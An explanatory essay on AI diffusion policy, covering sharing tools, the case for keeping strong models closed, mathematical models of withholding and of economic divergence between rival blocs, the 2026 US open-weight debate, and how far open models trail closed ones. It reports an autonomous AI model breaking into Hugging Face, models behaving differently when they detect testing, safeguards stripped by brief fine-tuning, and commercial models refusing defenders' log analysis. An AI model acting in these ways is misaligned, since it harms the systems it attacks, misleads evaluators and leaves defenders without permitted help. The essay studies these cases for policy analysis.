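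One of Buterin's examples is the European Union's rule that phones must use the same USB-C charging socket. Shared standards of this kind are already common in AI. Many companies accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, and OpenAI and Google were using Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software, within months of its release. A law could make such standards universal and stop a company from trapping its customers. But it would not help others match the leader's model, because customers who can easily change suppliers still don't learn how to build what those suppliers sell.

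Limits on non-compete agreements would help knowledge spread between companies, because researchers take what they have learned to their next employer. Former OpenAI staff, for example, founded Anthropic in 2021. But California, where both companies are based, has refused to enforce most such agreements since 1872, so the policy already applies to much of frontier AI development. It has helped produce several leading laboratories within a few miles of one another, but has done much less for other countries. A national ban in the United States would add little, and staff would still have to respect trade secrets.

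Copyleft licences let anyone use a program on condition that they publish the code of any modified version they distribute. A laboratory can avoid this obligation by training its own model from scratch without building on copyleft work. Under the most common copyleft licence, running a modified program as an online service does not count as distributing it, although a stricter licence requires the code to be shared in this case too. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights. Copyleft might bind the leading developers if open developers made something they could not do without, but at present open developers mostly depend on the leaders.

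Interoperability without permission would be the tool with the most direct effect. It is the right to connect a product to someone else's against the owner's wishes, as ad blockers do with websites. The nearest equivalent in AI is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Leading companies forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing so in January 2025. A legal right to distil would give competitors some of the leader's ability, which the other tools mostly fail to do. The leader could respond by charging more, showing less of the model's reasoning, or not releasing its best model at all.

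Buterin also suggests a tax on products in proportion to how proprietary they are, modelled on the European charge on carbon-intensive imports. A company that shared its technology would pay nothing. A large market such as the European Union could impose the tax on foreign laboratories without their government's consent, much as China once offered train contracts in exchange for technology. Laboratories might choose to pay or leave if they thought their lead was worth more than access to the market.

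Except for the freedom of staff to leave, all of these measures depend on the leader offering something to outsiders. None would automatically reach a model that a company keeps for its own research or that a government keeps secret, and those are the models where a lead would be most worrying. A law could require companies to share those models too, but only the government with power over the company could enforce it. If that government is racing a rival state, it has a strong reason not to.

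## The case for keeping the strongest models in few hands

Buterin wants to make powerful AI safe to share by spreading defences quickly. Others doubt that the defences will arrive in time. They would rather leave the strongest models with a small group of legally accountable developers, or with one joint project, and they accept that this would concentrate power to some extent.

People who want to keep the strongest models in few hands worry mainly that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A company that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but it can't recall weights that others have already copied. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence forbade military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models anyway.

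Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo this with a little more training. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), this takes only a few harmful examples, which the model itself can write. Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Most users would not need to know how to do this, since one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works better, but a user can still give the model that material to read.

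This matters most where attack is easier than defence. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei gave biology as an example. A capable enough model might help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. AI might design a vaccine sooner, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

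The danger also grows with the number of people who have the model. Suppose each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it. With five holders, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent. With 100 holders it is about 63 per cent, and with 1,000 a catastrophe is almost certain.

A small group might also find it easier to be careful. A laboratory that is three months ahead will lose its lead if it spends six months on safety tests, so it may cut them short. A single joint project with no close rival would not be under that pressure.

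Tech Policy Press replies that a laboratory can cut off only its own customers, and that most developers of strong open models are beyond the US government's control. If an attacker can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good, withholding an American one may not delay the attack by much.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of this problem. A laboratory has finished an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and has four options:

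- keep it behind a service that the laboratory controls
- give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later
- publish the weights immediately, with safeguards
- publish the weights immediately, with minimal restrictions

Three groups would use an openly released model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a withheld model, build their own or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect computer systems, often with little money.

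If the laboratory withholds its model, the chance that a group has found an adequate substitute after t years is:

chance of a substitute = 1 − e^(−λt)

The rate λ measures how quickly the group finds substitutes, and its average wait is 1/λ years. Publication gives everyone the model at once, so it helps a group only to the extent that the group would not have had a substitute anyway:

gain from publication = q × e^(−λt)

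Here q is how useful the model is to that group. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. It sets q at 1 for everyone and assumes that opportunistic attackers never find a substitute.

| | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Gain from publication after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
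| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Never find one | 0% | 1.00 |

Withholding a capability gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. In this example, they are 11 percentage points more likely than defenders to have the capability after a year. Publishing it would remove that difference but help opportunistic attackers most.

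To rank the four policies, Commey calculates the total welfare from each:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

The benefits b include competition, privacy and local control. H is the expected harm, and the discount rate ρ gives later years less weight. I is a one-off cost for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights. Harm consists of opportunistic misuse plus damage that rises with the gap between adversaries and defenders:

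gap = starting gap + q_S X_S − (q_D + ηn) X_D

X_S and X_D switch from 0 to 1 when adversaries and defenders, respectively, get the capability. The term ηn is the extra protection from having many different defenders, where n is how widely the policy reaches them and η is how productive their participation is.

In a simpler version, where damage rises in proportion to the gap, the best choice can depend on how fast adversaries find substitutes. The laboratory should keep control unless that speed passes a threshold, above which it should publish because withholding no longer prevents much. But if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, control is better at any speed, and if the benefits of openness are large enough, publication is always better.

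Giving defenders the model first creates a head start only if they install their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the chance of this as:

μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

If defenders need two years on average to install protection and adversaries need three months to find a substitute for the restricted model, a one-year head start lets the defenders finish first only 11 per cent of the time. A longer head start hardly helps, because adversaries usually find a substitute within the first few months.

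With Commey's illustrative values, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publication with safeguards came first in 44 per cent of them, a head start in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen. With wider ranges, permanent control came first in 32 per cent of cases and publication with safeguards in 33 per cent.

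Nobody has measured the rates that the result depends on. The model also treats access as all or nothing and assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, which rules out a leak that helps everyone at once. Its basic form assumes that defenders can use published weights immediately, though a small hospital might need months and expensive hardware to do so.

Most importantly, the harm from an irreversible disaster, I, is an input to the mathematical model. Someone who thinks an open AI model could cause a pandemic can set I high enough for permanent control to be the better choice, so the mathematical model does not refute Amodei's argument about biology. But it shows that people who want to withhold an AI model to buy time need evidence about who would be delayed.

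An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI later found that one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible for the attack. The incident shows that keeping a model inside one company does not always keep it under control, although, as Commey notes, it does not show that publishing the model would have prevented the attack.

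### Publishing in stages

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Today, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose several tiers of access, with common standards for deciding which models belong in each.

Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the AI developer Z.AI, propose a more detailed scheme. Developers publish "green" models in full, release "yellow" models in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of "red" ones. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer has to plan for the most dangerous version a skilled team could make from it. The threshold also depends on society's defences, so a model that is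 too dangerous to publish this year might be safe to publish next year.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Security partners tested the model first, then customers could use it online, and Z.AI published the weights last. This shows that a company can restrict a strong model at first and still publish its weights later. It is weaker evidence that staged release keeps people safe, especially as Z.AI helped write the framework that recommends the practice.

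Staged release depends on tests finding a model's dangers before the last stage. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and that small risks from successive releases can add up. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red category, it can't withdraw the model and must rely on other people's defences.

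### Why good intentions may not be enough

Keeping AI in few hands is safer only if the people in charge keep using it well. Critics of a single project sometimes compare it to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts even well-meaning owners.

Most people behave reasonably well partly because they need the cooperation of others with similar power, who can refuse to work with them, vote them out or take them to court. Someone with overwhelmingly powerful AI would need much less cooperation, so these pressures would weaken. Even if the founders of an AI project began with good intentions, those intentions developed under the old pressures and might fade as the pressures weaken. Great power also attracts people who want it for themselves, and they may replace the founders.

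Even a ruler who stays kind leaves everyone else dependent on that kindness. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a benevolent master is not free, because the master could interfere at any time. On this view, a project that can overrule the rest of the world wrongs people even if it makes them richer.

An international coalition would be more legitimate than one company or country if the public agreed to it and could supervise it, but there might not be time to arrange this if AI were advancing quickly. A few separate projects could restrain one another, though they might also collude. One project could instead train the strongest model and license many companies to adapt and sell it, but whoever controlled the licences could cut those companies off.

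This argument applies best to a project without rivals, whereas today's AI companies still face competitors, courts and governments. It also doesn't show that publishing everything is safer, since checks on a ruler don't stop a small group from making a virus. Having a handful of developers under strong outside supervision might reduce both dangers, but only if the supervision stayed strong as the developers became more powerful.

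### The American debate in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

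The government could not do the same to Chinese open models, so it considered discouraging Americans from using them. A government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

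OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, suspected them of seeking safety rules that would protect the largest companies from competition. Commey's paper gives some reason to suspect both sides. A company that sells access to a closed model profits from restrictions whether or not they make anyone safer. A company that benefits when a competitor's product becomes cheap may publish too much, because the harm from misuse falls on other people.

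On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. It argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026).

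Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. Quartz (2026) quotes him calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the government to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The White House did not adopt the last of these proposals. On 4 August it told companies about a voluntary testing scheme that would exempt open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) that the exemption also covers Chinese models. Open models might still face review if their abilities jump, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) from China's state news agency, 新华网.

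By mid-October the government had still not blacklisted the Chinese developers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) instead describes a mix of procurement bans, technical barriers to distillation and support for American open models.

Meta returned to open release on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a computer with one consumer graphics card (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). Zuckerberg also promised to publish the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 (金融界, *Meta押注“开放权重”AI*, 2026). OpenAI, which published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, returned to open release in August 2025 with gpt-oss but kept its strongest models closed.

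### What each policy does to the leader's lead

Commey's model covers a single AI model that never improves, so the gap closes once everyone has found a substitute. In reality, the laboratory would be building better models while it withheld the old one. The table shows how far ahead the laboratory would be when it published the old model's weights, if its capability doubled at a steady rate and its followers had nothing better than the old model.

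| Delay before publishing the weights | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every year | If it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (Kimi K3) | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 264 days (largest GPT-2) | 1.7 times | 4.5 times |
| 1.72 years (best policy with Commey's illustrative values) | 3.3 times | 36 times |

A short delay for testing does followers little harm. A delay of nearly two years could leave them far behind if progress is fast, although rivals with good models of their own would lose less. Defenders chosen for early access would avoid most of the delay, but the laboratory or government that chose them would gain influence over everyone who wanted early access.

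Two of Amodei's proposals would probably lengthen the American lead over China, though none would ban open models. With fewer chips, Chinese laboratories would find it harder to train new models, although they could still publish those they already had. Restricting distillation would close one of the few ways to learn from a closed model. Zuckerberg opposes such restrictions, arguing that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*).

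The effect of compulsory testing depends on when the test happens. If the law requires testing only before release, the leader can use its new model for research while everyone else waits. Testing before internal use would delay the leader too, and might have caught the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. But if one country required this and a rival did not, the delay would reduce the first country's lead or add to the rival's.

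## When a lead grows and when it fades: a model of two rivals

Diffusion narrows a leader's advantage, while the extra research, users and income that better AI brings can widen it. Whether the lead grows depends on which effect is stronger. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model to compare these effects.

A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening and that no policy available to the follower can reverse in time to matter. The advantage is in resources, so a country could have it without coercing anyone. The leader also doesn't need to start with a larger economy, as in Davidson's argument, because a short head start can create a widening gap between two equally rich rivals.

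### Four gaps and three equations

The rivals are two blocs, each of which could be a country or an alliance. Sytsma tracks four gaps between them:

- the technology gap, Δx, in how productive each bloc's technology is
- the deployment gap, Δz, in how much work each bloc gets AI to do
- the hardware gap, Δh, in the chips, data centres and power available to run AI
- the income gap, Δy, in output per person

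Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means that the two are equal, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has 100 times as much. Three equations give the yearly change in the first three gaps:

change in Δx = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tested |
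|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How fast the technology gap grows (if positive) or fades (if negative) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap fades as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap fades as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology gains from wider use | 0 to 1 |
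| ρ | How much better technology widens the leader's use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How strongly extra income leads to extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If λx is −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years when nothing else affects it. The term min(Δz, Δh) is the smaller of the two gaps, so the leader learns only from AI it has the hardware to run.

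The income gap follows from the other gaps. If investment responds quickly to productivity and hardware is plentiful, Δy = Δx + Δz. A leader with twice its rival's technology and three times its deployment then has six times its income. If hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz. Slow investment makes the income gap widen later, but it cannot stop technology and deployment from reinforcing each other.

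### Three ways for a lead to feed itself

Once the head start has faded, the outcome depends on the remaining terms. The simplest route to divergence is a positive λx, which would occur if the leader used its AI to improve its AI faster than the follower could copy the improvements. The gap then widens whatever values the other parameters take within Sytsma's ranges.

A lead can also grow when λx is negative, which means that technology is diffusing to the follower. Suppose hardware is plentiful. For any given technology gap, the deployment gap stops changing when ρΔx = −λzΔz, or Δz = ρΔx ÷ (−λz). At that point, wider use adds βρΔx ÷ (−λz) to the technology gap each year, while diffusion removes −λxΔx. The gap therefore grows if:

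βρ > λxλz

Both λ terms are negative, so their product is positive. Sytsma calls this loop the "development flywheel", in which better technology leads to wider use, which in turn improves the technology.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use more AI than its chips allow, so the loop has to run through its income. Better technology raises income, which pays for hardware, which permits wider use. The same reasoning, with Δh in place of Δz, gives the condition for this loop:

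βμ > λx(λh + μ)

A chip shortage therefore slows the leader but does not necessarily let the follower catch up, because the leader can spend its extra income on getting around the shortage.

Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with invented cases. In the "development flywheel" case, every gap fades quickly by itself, with all three λ terms at −0.2, but the feedback is strong, with β and ρ both at 0.9. In the "scaling wall" case, the λ terms are −0.25 and the feedback is very weak. A "stable gap" case lies in between. The times in the table below are calculated from Sytsma's values, assuming investment responds quickly.

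| | Development flywheel | Stable gap | Scaling wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| βρ compared with λxλz | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.005 < 0.0625 |
| Gap with plentiful hardware | Doubles about every year | Doubles about every 5 years | Halves about every 4 years |
| βμ compared with λx(λh + μ) | 0.09 > 0.02 | 0.01 < 0.015 | 0.0005 < 0.06 |
| Gap with scarce hardware | Doubles about every 4.5 years | Halves about every 32 years | Halves about every 3 years |

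In the stable gap case, much can depend on hardware. With enough chips, the leader would pull away, but in a shortage its lead fades so slowly that the follower would hardly notice. In the flywheel case, scarce hardware only delays the divergence.

The flywheel case assumes very strong feedback, however. With β at 0.9, a leader that used twice as much AI as its rival would improve its relative technology by 87 per cent in a year, before diffusion reduced the gain. Sytsma acknowledges that nobody has evidence for the size of β or ρ. The case shows that a lead can grow while technology diffuses, but it gives no reason to think that real feedback is this strong.

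### How fast diffusion would have to be

The equations can also be used to work out how much diffusion would stop the flywheel, although this calculation is not Sytsma's. With plentiful hardware, the deployment gap in the flywheel case settles at 4.5 times the technology gap, and wider use then increases the technology gap by 4.05 times its current size each year. Diffusion has to reduce the gap by at least as much, so λx would have to fall from −0.2 to about −4.05. At that rate, diffusion alone would halve the technology gap about every two months. The fastest diffusion that Sytsma tested halves it in 2.3 years.

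Weaker feedback makes the task much easier. The other values in this table are the same as in the flywheel case.

| Value of both β and ρ | Halving time needed, plentiful hardware | Halving time needed, scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 months | 9 months |
| 0.6 | 5 months | 14 months |
| 0.3 | 18 months | 28 months |

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that closes about 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader, which would halve the gap in about six and a half months. Diffusion at that speed would stop the strongest flywheel in the table if hardware were scarce, but not if it were plentiful. The comparison is rough because Gan measures capability on a different scale. Gan also chose the 10.6 per cent figure, rather than measuring it, to fit a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and would need a year to catch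 a leader that stopped.

Publishing a model's weights speeds up the spread of technology, but it does not give the follower the leader's data centres or what the leader learns from its customers. In Sytsma's terms, publishing the weights makes λx more negative and leaves β and μ much as they were. Stopping the strongest flywheel would be more realistic if open models also helped the follower put AI to use, so that the deployment gap faded faster too. With plentiful hardware, halving both gaps every nine months would be enough. But gaps in use can widen even as access spreads, as they did in Comin and Mestieri's data.

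Sharing what the leader learns from use can also stop the flywheel. If the λ terms stayed at −0.2, sharing would have to cut β from 0.9 to below 0.045, so the leader would have to share almost everything it learns.

Sharing may also speed up AI progress as a whole. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models laboratories whose improvements make further improvements easier. Each laboratory has a reproduction number, like that of an infectious disease. The effect of an improvement dies out if this number is below 1 and compounds if it is above 1. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.5 from each other's. Neither could sustain compounding improvement alone, but together they reach 1.1.

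In one of Burtsev's scenarios, closed laboratories gradually drift apart and take 6.1 years to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it. In another, laboratories that share their advances take 2.8 years, despite putting a fifth less effort into research. These figures rest on illustrative parameters. In Sytsma's model, λx measures whether the leader's advantage reinforces itself, so AI progress could accelerate across the whole field without λx being positive. Openness might therefore keep the gap between rivals small while leaving everyone less time to adapt.

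### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Because most of the parameters are very uncertain, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values, each run covering 20 years. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly.

Between 20 and 24 per cent of runs converged, depending on these settings. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

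| Length of head start | 100-fold income gap, fast investment | 100-fold income gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

To get from equality to a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader has to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire output for ten years to match one year of that spending.

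The remaining runs diverged more slowly. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages too, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower. A gap of that size would leave the follower with plenty of resources to respond.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had little effect on how many runs converged. Convergence depends on the balance between feedback and diffusion, and the head start only determines the size of the initial gap.

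About 96 per cent of the runs with a 100-fold gap had self-reinforcing technology, and these took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Another 80 runs relied on reinvestment in hardware. Only two relied on the flywheel with plentiful hardware, mainly because a leader that keeps expanding its use of AI soon runs short of chips.

### Stopping a leader that is already ahead

Sytsma next tested whether a follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. One strategy, full-stack denial, cuts the leader off from advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. The other, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to discourage third countries from adopting the leader's AI.

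| Policy | 100-fold gaps averted, with self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gaps averted, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well without self-reinforcing technology because it weakens several links in the loop at once. In the runs without this technology where strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it still delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years. With self-reinforcing technology, the average delay was only 1.3 years.

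Strong denial does poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma's "strong" policy lowers λx by only 0.06. If λx is 0.3, it falls to 0.24, and the gap continues to reinforce itself. A policy that did more to slow the leader's research would avert more of the extreme outcomes. Strong denial also worked better when the follower acted earlier, at a much smaller income gap, averting about a quarter of the extreme outcomes that involved self-reinforcing technology.

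It is hard to see how a follower could carry out such a policy against a rival five times as rich. Today's controls on advanced chips work in the opposite direction. The United States is ahead in AI and uses them to hold China back. A follower would need to control something the leader could not make or get elsewhere.

The figure of 92.8 per cent rests on only about 80 runs, and it is hard to reconcile with the definition of a decisive economic advantage. If the follower can prevent most of these outcomes after the leader is already five times as rich, the leader's advantage was reversible. Sytsma's test for a decisive advantage detects whether a gap would widen if nobody intervened, but the definition also depends on whether the follower could realistically intervene.

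### Why the percentages are not probabilities

Sytsma drew each parameter uniformly from its range. The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so technology is self-reinforcing from the start in about 62 per cent of runs, and all of those runs diverge. The high share of extreme outcomes therefore mostly reflects the choice of range.

About 2,500 of Sytsma's 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of these (roughly 78 per cent) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the 1,500 or so without it, only 82 (about 5 per cent) did. Someone who thinks self-reinforcing technology is more or less likely than Sytsma's range implies can reweight the results.

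| Chance that technology is self-reinforcing | Share of runs with a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

Like the original shares, these depend on the ranges chosen for everything else, so they are not forecasts. But changing one disputed assumption can move the result from about one run in eight to more than two in three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, though it is getting stronger.

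The upper limit of 0.50 for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives diffusion. Under these assumptions, the technology gap would widen by about 0.5 a year. But the equation multiplies λx by the existing gap, so a λx of 0.5 widens the gap by 0.5 a year only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The leader gains less than the estimate implies when the gap is smaller, and more when it is larger.

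Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, so a bloc can keep raising its output by running more AI without running short of workers. An appendix to the RAND report relaxes this assumption and finds that doing so could widen or narrow the income gap, depending on how much AI each bloc already uses. But the appendix concentrates on cases where AI can still largely substitute for people. If only people could do some essential jobs, those jobs would limit the leader's output however much AI it had, and the follower would have more time to catch up.

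The two blocs in the model do not trade goods or services. Selling AI to the follower would raise the follower's income and spread the technology, but Sytsma notes that it could also weaken the follower's incentive to develop its own. The blocs also cannot lose control of their AI, so the model excludes the possibility that an AI system wins.

### Whether the gap would stop growing

Sytsma's equations are linear, so once a gap starts to reinforce itself, it grows without limit. The gaps are logarithms, so each time a gap doubles, the ratio between leader and follower squares. In the flywheel case with plentiful hardware, the gap doubles about every year. A leader with twice the follower's technology would therefore have four times as much after one year, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. A 10 per cent lead would become a 21-fold lead in five years. Nothing in economic history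 resembles this, and the equations can't describe such a race for long.

Sytsma notes in a footnote that the gap would stay finite if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened. In the model's equations, catch-up already grows in proportion to the gap, but so does the feedback that helps the leader, so catch-up would have to grow more than proportionally for the gap to level off.

In Gan's model, the gap can settle at a fixed size when the leader's speed does not depend on the size of its lead. Suppose that each month the leader advances by 10 points, the follower's own research adds 2, and diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap. The gap stops growing at about 75 points, because diffusion then gives the follower the other 8 points a month it needs to match the leader's pace. At that point the follower is seven and a half months behind. If both sides' research becomes twice as fast, the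 gap settles at about 151 points, but the lag is still seven and a half months.

Economists have long asked whether catch-up strengthens with distance. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares two ways a country might catch up with the most productive one. In the optimistic version, the benefit from copying grows with the ratio between their productivity levels, because there is more to copy. In the pessimistic version, the benefit has a ceiling, perhaps because a country that is far behind cannot use the most advanced methods. Sytsma's equation lies between the two.

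| Leader's level as a multiple of the follower's | Strength of catch-up, optimistic version | Sytsma's equation | Pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 99 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

Suppose the leader's productivity grows by 5 per cent a year and the follower's would grow by 2 per cent through its own efforts. Copying adds 2 percentage points for each unit in the table. In the optimistic version, the leader ends up 2.5 times as productive as the follower and stays there, because copying then adds the 3 points the follower needs to grow as fast as the leader. In the pessimistic version, copying always adds less than 2 points, so the follower grows by less than 4 per cent a year and keeps falling further behind.

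Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the pessimistic one fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years, while most of the others gained ground. By 1995 the threshold had risen slightly, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

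If AI spreads in the same way, Sytsma's equations may overstate how well followers that are very far behind would do. A rival with its own chips, engineers and research labs would probably be above the threshold and could keep within a fixed distance of the leader. A country without them could fall further behind every year, even if it were free to download every model the leader published.

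## How far open models trail the best closed ones

Sytsma's model depends on how fast followers catch up, which nobody has measured for whole economies. It has been measured for AI models, because open weights have known release dates and anyone can test them against older closed models.

### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure the lag by taking an open model's test score when its weights come out, finding the first closed model that scored as high, and counting the time between the two releases. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index Raschka uses, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level.

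The lag then grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later.

The lag between open models and the best closed ones is shorter when measured on release day than when averaged over time. Suppose a new open model comes out every four months and is always 64 days behind at release. The lag grows to about 184 days before the next release brings it back down, so it averages about 124 days. It would then be accurate to say that open models are two months behind at release or four months behind on average.

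The lag is also based on past results. It is the age of the closed model that an open one has matched, so it doesn't show how long later open models will take to match today's best closed model. Nobody will know how long Claude Fable 5.2's lead lasted until an open model matches its 368 points.

An open model can trail the best closed models by only a few months and still perform much worse. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out in July 2026. That month, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared its hacking ability with that of the strongest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most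 reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. On another test, the best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while K3 did so in none.

### The measurements

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the lag on each day in a period, it takes the best open model then available and counts back to the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. It then averages these gaps. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it reported four months for the year so far, with the best closed model ahead by an average of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

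The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a much longer lag. It treats AI models like students who have taken different exams, and estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This lets CAISI compare models that were not all given the same tests. In April 2026 it found that the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. GPT-5.5, released the day before V4 Pro, had about 12 times its odds of solving a given task.

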